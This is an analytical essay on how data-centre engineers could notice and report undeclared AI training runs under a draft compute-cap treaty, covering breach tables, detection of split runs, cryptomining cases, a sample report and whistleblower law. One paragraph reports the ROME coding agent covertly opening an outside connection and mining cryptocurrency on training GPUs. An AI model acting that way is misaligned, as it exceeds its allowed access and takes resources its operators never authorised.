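Nobody appears to have tested a false label on working engineers, so any estimate of how long it would fool them is a judgment. If a training run on 8,000 chips were labeled "customer serving" but not otherwise disguised, site reliability and cluster-operations staff would probably stop believing the label within a few days. People who see only bills and job names could believe it for much longer, as could staff at a company where no one can open both the request logs and the scheduler.

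A training run disguised as inference could plausibly deceive an engineer for its whole duration if the engineer relied on one kind of reading. It would be less likely to deceive a team that compared customer tokens with GPU-hours, unless the run took up only a small part of a busy serving cluster. This judgment is less certain because the disguises were tested in simulations or on only a few chips.

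With reinforcement learning and other mixed work, staff could be right about what the machines are doing and still not know whether it breaches the agreement. Staff who can track the outputs and the deliveries of weights would probably recognize reinforcement learning. If the weights are updated at another site, staff without that access could believe for months that they were running ordinary internal inference. If the machines are generating synthetic data, that belief would be correct, and the work would be a violation only if the wording of the agreement made it one.

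## Which breaches each kind of engineer could see

To recognize a breach, an engineer needs access to the right systems and some knowledge of what the operator declared. A training job on 1,000 chips looks the same whether or not the verifier has approved it.

The table below assumes that engineers know the relevant part of the declaration, and that the operator may have mislabeled the computation but hasn't disguised it. "Clear" means an engineer's ordinary records contradict the declaration and leave few innocent explanations. "Suggestive" means the records look odd but have a common innocent explanation. "Invisible" means the records look the same as they would if the operator were complying. These marks are judgments rather than test results.

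| Breach | Site reliability | Cluster operations | Network | Facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared run continues past its cap | Invisible | Clear | Suggestive | Suggestive |
| Large undeclared run on a cluster declared for customers | Clear | Clear | Suggestive | Suggestive |
| Run just above a low cap at a very large site | Invisible | Suggestive | Invisible | Invisible |
| Run split into successive jobs on one cluster | Invisible | Clear | Suggestive | Invisible |
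| Run split across sites | Invisible | Suggestive | Suggestive | Invisible |
| Undeclared cluster, for staff not cleared to work on it | Invisible | Suggestive | Suggestive | Suggestive |

The next table gives the likeliest innocent explanation for each breach, and what an engineer would need to know to rule it out.

| Breach | What staff see first | Likeliest innocent explanation | What they need from the declaration |
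|---|---|---|---|
| Run past its cap | A job still running after its planned end | Crashes or slow hardware delayed it | Declared FLOP, chips and end date |
| Large undeclared run | Full load with few customer requests | Batch inference or a scientific simulation | The cluster's declared use |
| Run just above a low cap | One long job on about 1,000 chips | An approved research run | A list of approved runs, with chips and dates |
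| Successive jobs | Each job starts from the last one's checkpoint | The scheduler's time limit | Whether the operator counted the jobs as one run |
| Run split across sites | Regular transfers to and from another site | Routine copying of data | What the other sites declared |
| Undeclared cluster | Power, parts or cables for a place nobody will discuss | A confidential customer | The list of declared sites |

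Few engineers would have the information in the last column, because declarations go to the verifier and may contain trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check the declarations that concern their own work. An employee would read them on a supervised computer, with one person from the operator and one from the verifier in the room but unable to see the screen. An engineer who had never suspected anything might then notice that a run's declared end date had passed weeks earlier.

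### A declared run that goes on too long

Suppose the verifier has approved a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100s. At 40% utilization it should take 26 days, but on day 58 the job is still running. By then it has used about 1.4 million GPU-hours.

The hours alone don't prove that the run has broken the draft treaty's cap. At 40% utilization it has done about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the cap. At 20% it would only just have reached the cap, and the training jobs that Pedersen and colleagues studied averaged 25%. Cluster-operations staff can settle the question with the detailed GPU counters. If the counters show 40%, an error of 2.6 percentage points still leaves the total between 1.9 and 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The counters might not be accurate enough for a run much closer to the cap, because an error of that size equals about two days of running.

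The operator might instead end the job on time and start a new one from its last checkpoint. The draft treaty would probably treat the new job as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP, an amount 1,000 H100s reach in about three days. Storage records would connect the two jobs if they showed the new one reading the old one's checkpoint.

Network and facilities staff would see the same ports and racks stay busy after the declared end date, but a new, legal job could also keep them busy. Site reliability engineers would have nothing to compare, since the run never had any customers.

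### Undeclared runs, large and small

A large undeclared training run on a cluster declared as serving customers would contradict both the request logs and the scheduler records. Power and traffic readings alone would be less conclusive, because batch work or a simulation could also produce them.

The run would be much harder to notice on a cluster declared for training. Suppose the verifier has approved three runs there and the operator adds a fourth. Having no customers, synchronized traffic and steady power draw is normal on such a cluster, so site reliability, network and facilities staff would see nothing wrong. Cluster-operations staff could notice the extra run, but only by checking each job against the list of approved runs.

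The same is true of a run just above the 10^24 cap at a site with 100,000 H100s. The site could hold a hundred jobs of 1,000 chips at once, so one more would not stand out. But cluster-operations staff can check the job against the approved list without calculating whether it has passed the cap. A training job on 1,000 H100s reaches 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty requires approval, in about seven hours, so any such job that lasts longer than a day should be on the list. If a job isn't listed, staff still have to establish whether it is training, and they may be able to tell from its command and script.

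Facilities staff would probably notice a run of this size only if the operator had reported its racks as idle.

### Runs split into pieces

An operator could divide one run into successive jobs and declare each as a separate run. Splitting a run at the cap into jobs below the approval level would take more than 100 jobs, each lasting about seven hours on 1,000 H100s. Cluster-operations staff would see a long chain of jobs, each loading the checkpoint saved by the previous one. Such chains are common because many schedulers limit how long a job can run. To recognize the breach, staff would need to know that the operator had declared the jobs as separate runs.

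If the pieces run at the same time in different places, staff at each site see only a small training job. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for cloud companies to find both kinds of split. Compute structuring means splitting or altering computing work to avoid regulation, much as some people split bank deposits to avoid a reporting rule. The proposal rests on five assumptions:

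1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can supply enough chips for the largest training runs.
2. These companies can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body.
5. A developer wants to finish training a new model within about 18 months.

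The cloud company compares each job with three thresholds, for total arithmetic, arithmetic per second and bandwidth between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. For each customer, the company then adds up the flagged jobs that ran one after another, and the flagged jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total or rate exceeds a set limit, the customer faces an inspection.

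Seferis and Fist conclude that the method would catch every kind of split they considered, unless the pieces can train almost independently. They reasoned through the cases but didn't test the method on recorded or simulated jobs. The argument is strongest for successive jobs, because dividing a run over time doesn't reduce its total arithmetic. For simultaneous jobs, they argue that even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave exchanges large and regular enough to recognize.

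Rahman and Tajdari object that the method depends on each cloud company recognizing what its own chips are doing, which a customer could prevent by disguising the training. Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can add activity but can't remove the arithmetic that a run needs, so a disguised run would still exceed the arithmetic threshold. Much lawful work would exceed it too. For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs above 10^24 FLOP. If the cloud company counts the operations its chips could do at their peak rate, a chatbot on 1,000 H100s would pass that threshold in 12 days. Someone would then have to separate the training from the chatbots, and the engineers who run the machines are well placed to do it.

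The method is a poor fit for the draft treaty's much lower cap. A threshold in the same proportion to that cap would be 10^22 FLOP, which two servers with eight H100s each could pass in about a week. Also, many more than ten companies can rent out 1,000 chips.

The method can't connect pieces of a run at different companies without information sharing, which is only partly in place today. Heim and colleagues expect one company to link jobs across its own data centers fairly easily, but they consider it hard to piece together a run divided among several companies. They add that a customer would struggle to find more than ten providers with enough capacity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also calls detection challenging unless providers share information. It cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, whose sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes. A network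 engineer at one such site might see a regular spike in outside traffic but would not know what the other sites had declared.

### Many small sites

The draft treaty doesn't require operators to register clusters of up to 16 H100s. Rahman built a simulator to estimate how many such sites a hidden run would need if it could last about two years. The repair counts in this table are estimates for sites that run for the whole two years and have one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, the rate in Meta's Llama 3 run.

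| Size of run | Sites | Repairs over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 40 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 190 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 27,000 |

Rahman argues that a run spread over hundreds or thousands of sites needs many people to buy, install and maintain the equipment, and that each of them could report it. The argument is persuasive for a run of 10^26 FLOP but much weaker for one at the 10^24 cap, since one trusted technician could make 11 repairs in two years. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says that an operator couldn't guarantee the silence of every technician at "tens of thousands of nodes", but the largest run in Rahman's later paper needs fewer than 5,000 sites.

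The simulator's results are also uncertain at this scale. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model.

Rahman proposes adding a memory limit to the definition of a cluster that operators must register. In the larger cases, an operator would then need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, which would increase the number of potential witnesses. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against companies and other private groups but not against governments, because one country's program can't easily reach people who work for another.

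### An undeclared cluster

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of verification and enforcement methods, traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. It estimates that many of the rest are also traceable, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, about 1,000 of them could complete a run at the 10^24 cap in a month. According to the study, a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but a hidden one can't be ruled out.

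Anyone who works at an undeclared facility could recognize the breach just by knowing that the site isn't on the list of declared sites. No other breach could be identified by a facilities technician who knows nothing about the workload. But the operator would choose its staff for their loyalty, and Baker and colleagues warn that it might also monitor them.

Staff without clearance might still notice resources going to the cluster. Cluster-operations staff might see servers removed from the inventory with no new location recorded. A network engineer might receive an order for a fast link to an unfamiliar address. An electrician might find a feed carrying a megawatt, enough for nearly a thousand H100s, to a room that isn't on the plans. They would see none of this if the operator had built the cluster elsewhere and bought everything through another company.

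### Who else would know

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about each of three violations.

| Violation | Employees who would have information |
|---|---|
| False declaration about AI development or use | Researchers and engineers on the project; officials who order or coordinate the violation; specialists who defeat monitoring |
| Undeclared use of a known cluster | The same groups, plus staff who oversee or manage the cluster |
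| Undeclared cluster | The same researchers, officials and specialists, plus construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; people who design and set up the cluster; finance, procurement and legal staff |

The heading of the original table reads "some employees", so it doesn't rule out other witnesses. The table leaves out people who might know only that something doesn't match. It doesn't name site reliability engineers, for example, although an engineer responsible for a chatbot with almost no requests would have some of the best evidence that a known cluster had an undeclared use.

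The list for false declarations includes no infrastructure staff. That makes sense for lies about a model's safety tests, which engineers can't check from the machines. But cluster-operations staff can count GPU-hours, so leaving them out makes less sense when the operator has understated the size of a run.

The many witnesses listed for an undeclared cluster may be less useful than they appear. A supplier's employee who shipped 125 servers knows where they went but not whether the buyer declared them. Finance and legal staff are more likely to know both.

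### What reduces the number of witnesses

An operator can limit what each engineer sees by restricting access. The strongest checks combine records that belong to different teams, such as customer tokens and GPU-hours. If no one outside a small group can open both, several of the "clear" marks in the table become "suggestive". Companies also restrict access for ordinary security reasons, so restricted access alone is weak evidence of a breach.

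A dedicated cluster hides a run from more people, because it has no other users who would notice a large job taking their chips. It also lets the operator assign a separate team, whose members may know a great deal about the run. An inspector could ask the remaining staff which colleagues moved to that team and when.

Automation also reduces the number of people who could notice a breach, but less visibly. NVIDIA (2026) describes using AI agents to run its own clusters. Site reliability engineers often have to check several dashboards, covering chips, networks, hardware and scheduling, to find out what is wrong with a training job. An engineer who does this is also the most likely to notice that the job doesn't match its declaration. If an AI agent does it instead, the evidence may exist only in the agent's logs.

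The clearest 2026 evidence of how much human work remains comes from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. The abstract of a QCon AI talk, *Supercomputers and AI Agents for Self-Remediation at Azure High Performance Computing* (2026), says that a year earlier each new cluster required more people, but that Microsoft now manages its AI supercomputers across US data centers with "near-constant human effort", while AI agents handle routine failures and pass some problems to people. The abstract doesn't say how many people remain, but if the claim is right, an operator could add a cluster without adding anyone to the team that watches over it. Google's *AI in SRE* describes similar agents that respond to incidents on their own, within strict limits on what they may do.

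If hardware failed at the Llama 3 rate, faults would stop a run at the 10^24 cap about 11 times, and people would still have to replace the broken parts. Automation therefore removes the cluster-operations staff who understand the training job before the technicians, who may know little about it.

Automation could also reduce the number of researchers who know about a run. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to do much of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect, and considers them much harder to detect than human researchers. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. An operator could remove that behavior, but the people who removed it would then be witnesses.

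### Unauthorized work that staff have found

The closest real cases to an undeclared training run involve cryptocurrency mining, because both use a lot of computing power on machines meant for something else.

Staff at Clemson University noticed that several servers in the Palmetto research cluster were always at 100% processor and memory use, even when no one was using them for research. According to EdScoop's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer*, they traced the load to cryptocurrency mining within days, using software that combined server and network records. Someone had apparently broken into a student's account. A security researcher told EdScoop that a very busy supercomputer "might look very normal", so the staff might have missed the mining if researchers had been using those servers.

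Poor performance alerted CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, to the misuse of its supercomputers. The Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020) says the agency detected a "serious impairment" of its systems and reported it immediately. According to iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer*, a contractor who worked on data archiving and software support had been mining on two supercomputers for just over a month. The mining earned A$9,422 and cost CSIRO A$76,668 in lost capacity.

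*Employee jailed for using Baidu servers to mine crypto* (Udemans, 2020) describes a longer case, in which a search operations and maintenance engineer at the Chinese internet company Baidu installed mining software on 200 servers between April and July 2018. Baidu noticed unusual activity, investigated and called the police. A training run at the 10^24 cap could use fewer servers and finish in a month, so it could end before an investigation that slow began.

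In a more recent case, the miner was an AI agent. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning of ROME, a model that writes and runs code. The first warning came from a firewall at Alibaba Cloud, not from the training curves, when the firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers early one morning. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack, but the alerts kept returning. The team then compared the times of the alerts with the training records and found that the model had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to.

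We can't estimate a detection rate from these cases, because mining that nobody noticed doesn't appear in the news. They do show that staff can notice a general sign, such as unexplained load or slow jobs, and find the cause later. Infrastructure staff also aren't always neutral witnesses, since workers with technical support or operations duties did the mining at CSIRO and Baidu.

A training run ordered by management would set off fewer of these alarms. A miner takes capacity that belongs to someone else, but managers can openly assign chips to a run and give other users a reason for the lost capacity. The job would run under an authorized account and might not need to contact a suspicious address outside the company.

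The response would also be different if management had ordered the work. An engineer's question might go to someone who already knew the answer and could close the ticket with a plausible explanation, whereas Baidu and CSIRO wanted to know who was using their machines and both went to the police. Pressing further could lead to retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers it examined faced retaliation, although it drew them from public lists of notable cases, which may not be typical.

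Some undeclared runs would be more like the mining cases. A customer might deceive a cloud company, or a research team might hide a run from its own executives. The company would have its own reasons to find the run, such as the cost of the chips and its liability under the agreement. Engineers who noticed the run could expect their managers to investigate.

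## Checking a suspicion and reporting it

An engineer who notices something odd usually has one reading and several possible explanations for it. Nobody appears to have published a procedure for checking whether the cause is an undeclared training run, but the records that infrastructure engineers already use suggest a sensible order of work:

1. Write down what the reading showed, when, and which system it came from.
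2. Rule out ordinary causes.
3. Look for a second, independent signal in systems the engineer normally uses.
4. Compare both with the declaration, or with whatever part of it the engineer can see.
5. Note the times, the number of machines and the systems involved, and stop there.

Ordinary causes are worth checking first because they are much more common and often take only minutes to check. A burn-in test (a stress test of new or repaired hardware) should match a delivery or repair ticket. Evaluations end within hours, and batch inference normally keeps running when one server fails.

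A declared training run may also have moved from another cluster, perhaps because its old building needed maintenance. The job would begin by reading a checkpoint from the old cluster, and the old chips would become free at about the same time. Moving a run without updating the declaration might break a reporting rule, but it wouldn't add any training the verifier didn't know about.

A second reading adds little evidence if it shows the same thing as the first. Chip power and coolant temperature, for example, both show only that the chips are busy. A more useful second reading is one that would look different if the remaining innocent explanation were true. Suppose the odds that an oddity is undeclared training start at 1 to 50. A first sign that is five times as likely with training as with the innocent explanations raises the odds to 1 to 10. A second, independent sign that is ten times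 as likely with training makes the odds even, while one that only repeats the first leaves them at 1 to 10.

The engineer should use only the systems they already use for work. Opening a workload's code or copying files could break a contract or the law, and the verifier doesn't need the engineer to do it. Baker and colleagues propose letting whistleblowers describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but not hand over models, data or code outside a system designed to keep them confidential. Customer conversations should also stay where they are, since the engineer can read a token count from a dashboard without opening them.

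Asking a colleague what the machines are doing is routine and often turns up an ordinary explanation. If managers ordered the run, however, asking alerts them that someone has noticed, so the engineer should make notes first. A lawyer's advice is worth getting before any report leaves the company. Long delays are risky, because some systems delete or compress their records within hours or weeks.

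### From an odd reading to a testable statement

This example applies the same order to the night-shift engineer's case, with some invented details. The engineer works in site reliability and can open the dashboards for requests, chips and storage, the repair tickets, and the incident log. The engineer can't open the job scheduler or the declaration, but everyone on the team knows that the cluster's 4,000 H100s are supposed to serve a chatbot.

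Repair tickets show that the 375 servers holding the 3,000 busy chips have been in service for months, so a burn-in test is unlikely. Evaluations would have ended long ago. The tickets contain no record of a run moving in from another site, but the engineer can't rule that out without seeing the company's other sites.

Batch inference would explain the steady load and the shortage of requests, but it wouldn't normally explain why all 3,000 chips stopped when one server failed. A shared fault might, since a broken switch or a storage outage can stop many independent programs at once. However, the incident log contains no record of such a fault on the fourth night, and the other 1,000 chips kept serving customers.

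The engineer then checks the storage dashboard for a second signal. The 375 servers write about 840 gigabytes in a short burst every two hours, which is the size of a checkpoint for a model with 70 billion weights at 12 bytes each. Batch inference would write less data, at a steadier rate. If every chip generated 1,000 tokens a second and each token took four bytes, the 3,000 chips would write about 86 gigabytes in two hours.

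The request dashboard helps check the declared use. Customers send and receive 40 billion tokens a day, and the replicas known to be serving them can handle about 800 tokens a second per chip. At that rate, 580 chips running all day could do the work. The 1,000 chips outside the group of 3,000 have enough capacity even for a busy afternoon, so the chatbot doesn't need the 3,000.

"The company is secretly training a model" would be a poor report, because it claims something the engineer doesn't know and gives the verifier nowhere to start. This version is more useful:

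| Part of the report | Contents |
|---|---|
| Place | Hall 2, rows 5 to 12; about 375 servers with eight H100s each |
| Period | 03:00 on March 3 to at least 03:00 on March 12, local time |
| Observations | Near full power day and night. All 3,000 chips went idle at 23:14 on March 6, when one server failed, and restarted together at 23:34. Storage writes of about 840 GB every two hours |
| Source | Central dashboards, with chip readings every 10 seconds; no readings taken on the servers themselves |
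| Scale | 648,000 GPU-hours; if this was training at 30–50% utilization, 7 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Unlikely causes | Burn-in test, evaluations, shared fault on March 6, batch inference |
| Causes not excluded | Scientific simulation; declared run moved from another site |
| Not known | The model, the job's owner, the wording of the declaration |
| Test | The scheduler should show one job on about 375 servers, with a restart at 23:34 on March 6. Hundreds of separate jobs would count strongly against training |

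The last row matters most because it lists what would prove the engineer wrong. The verifier can answer one of the open questions immediately by checking whether another site declared a run that stopped around March 3.

### Giving staff a safe way to report

Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary secure internet tools, such as encrypted connections and the anonymity network Tor, weren't designed for people who may be on camera or using a compromised computer. To let employees report suspicions, they propose that the operator regularly send the relevant ones to a nearby office that the verifier has physically secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit wouldn't give a whistleblower away. Employees whom the operator doesn't watch closely could still report online.

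Having every employee visit would be impractical at the largest companies. Amazon's cloud business has around 100,000 employees, so the verifier would have to choose among them, and the operator might send the wrong people. Baker and colleagues suggest checking employees' publications and social media, testing whether they know what their role requires, and asking whether the number of people sent is normal for the work. Publications won't help much with electricians or network engineers. On-call schedules and the names on repair tickets would better show who runs a cluster.

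During a visit, employees could use the supervised computer described earlier to check declarations about their own work. The verifier would take a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the file to confirm that the operator had shown employees the same declaration it had filed. The verifier could also ask employees for facts that should match the declaration, which can work even if they suspect nothing. For example, an electrician who is asked how much power Hall 2 normally draws may contradict a declaration without knowing that it exists.

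To limit leaks, the operator and the verifier would agree in advance on what the verifier may ask. Employees could then tell their employer if the verifier pressed them for trade secrets.

Other arrangements would give staff more chances to speak. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and suggests similarly placing auditors inside AI companies. An engineer could then mention an odd reading to an auditor they saw every day. Scher also suggests that companies regularly submit compliance statements signed by five or more employees from different divisions. If cluster operations were one of those divisions, a company hiding a training run would need a signatory there who was willing to lie or knew too little to object.

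Financial rewards could encourage engineers to report suspicions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information helps to collect, and Baker and colleagues put its awards for 2023 at $600 million, which implies at least $2 billion in fines. They suggest that a verifier might pay only for allegations it can confirm independently, so that people have less reason to invent them. But an honest engineer could then go unpaid because the logs needed to confirm the report had expired. A government that broke a treaty might also never pay a fine, so the treaty's members would need another way to fund the rewards.

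Baker and colleagues doubt that any of this would work against a determined operator. The operator might divide the work so finely, and choose such loyal people, that every accomplice would lie. This objection is strongest for a secret site with its own staff. At a known data center, the operator would also have to hide the evidence from engineers who aren't accomplices and have no reason to lie about a power reading.

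### What a report can direct, and what a mistake costs

With a specific report, the verifier knows which records to request and where to put a meter. The power drawn by the 3,000 chips in the example could be lost in the normal variation of a large site's load, but it would be most of the load on the switchboards that supply rows 5 to 12. If the job were still running, the verifier could install a fast meter there for a day and look for the iteration cadence. If it had ended, the scheduler history, storage logs and power readings from March 6 could still show whether it stopped as described.

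Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read such logs on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do, and look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Facilities staff could tell them in a report which room to search. An agreement could treat an operator's refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as an example of how to inspect a site outside the normal schedule. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, and that country can't refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

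The details that make a report useful can also identify its author. If inspectors ask only about 23:14 on March 6, the operator can look up who was on shift. Inspectors should therefore request records for the whole hall over several weeks, preferably as part of a routine visit.

A false report does little harm if the verifier checks records first and stops when they show an innocent cause. Shutting down machines does much more harm. At $2 per GPU-hour, stopping 3,000 H100s for a day would cost about $144,000, and stopping a site with 100,000 would cost $4.8 million. Inspectors might also see confidential work needlessly, and a government could plant false reports to get inspectors into a rival's data centers. An employer can also retaliate against someone who made an honest mistake, just as it can against someone whose suspicion was right.

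### Which laws protect infrastructure staff

No verifier for a compute cap exists yet, so an engineer who found an undeclared training run today would have to report it to a superior or a public authority. Legal protection for the engineer depends on who employs them and what they allege.

California's SB 53 gives special protection to a "covered employee", defined in the statute, as published by FindLaw, as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees may report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that the definition could include anyone responsible for information security, or only a company's safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The broad reading might cover a cluster-operations engineer who controls access to model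 weights, while the narrow one leaves out nearly all infrastructure staff.

Any employee in California may report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, including SB 53. But SB 53 sets no cap on training, so an undeclared run isn't a violation in itself. The engineer would have to connect it to something the law forbids, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's published safety framework. An engineer who has seen only the machines will rarely know enough to do that.

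SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP also leaves out most employers. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known developers above it, OpenAI and xAI. Neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law covers contractors, although one who worked full time for a single company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, but up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

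The EU's rules cover more people. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, this protection starts in August 2026. The directive covers contractors and the staff of subcontractors and suppliers, so it could protect a technician from an outside maintenance firm. The Act also comes closer to requiring a declaration. A company that plans to offer a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training will pass 10^25 FLOP. An engineer could report a company that failed to notify the Commission, but a run at the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would be too small to require notification.

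The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that isn't yet law, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law. It would also protect them if they report a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay.

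Infrastructure engineers would find parts of the bill hard to use because no federal law caps training and GPU-hours don't show that a model is dangerous. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that employees of an AI company's contractors may have no protection against the AI company. A landlord couldn't fire its technician for making a protected report, but the AI company might be able to have the technician removed from the site. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to protect employees' visa status, which an employer could otherwise use to silence them.

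The bill has made little progress. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action on the bill between its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025 and June 2026. In June 2026, two of its sponsors offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The watchdog group POGO reported in September that the Senate had voted against bringing the defense bill to the floor and might negotiate with the House using only its committee's version. In that case, the amendment would become law only if the negotiators added it. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would also protect employees and contractors, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says it covers only reports of violations of federal law.

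None of these measures protects an engineer who reports their own government to a foreign or international body. In the text published by CounselStack, SB 53's special protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The Senate bill covers reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress. The EU directive allows reports to national authorities and EU institutions, but not to the verifier of a separate treaty. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it might not protect someone who reports a run that the US government ordered.

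Giving a foreign inspector information about a government project could be a crime if the information is classified, so countries that joined a treaty would have to change their laws to make such reports legal. They could also offer asylum, which Scher suggests extending to the whistleblower's family. Asylum wouldn't help people who can't leave the country. They would depend on visits to the verifier's office being routine, so that a visit to report something wouldn't stand out.
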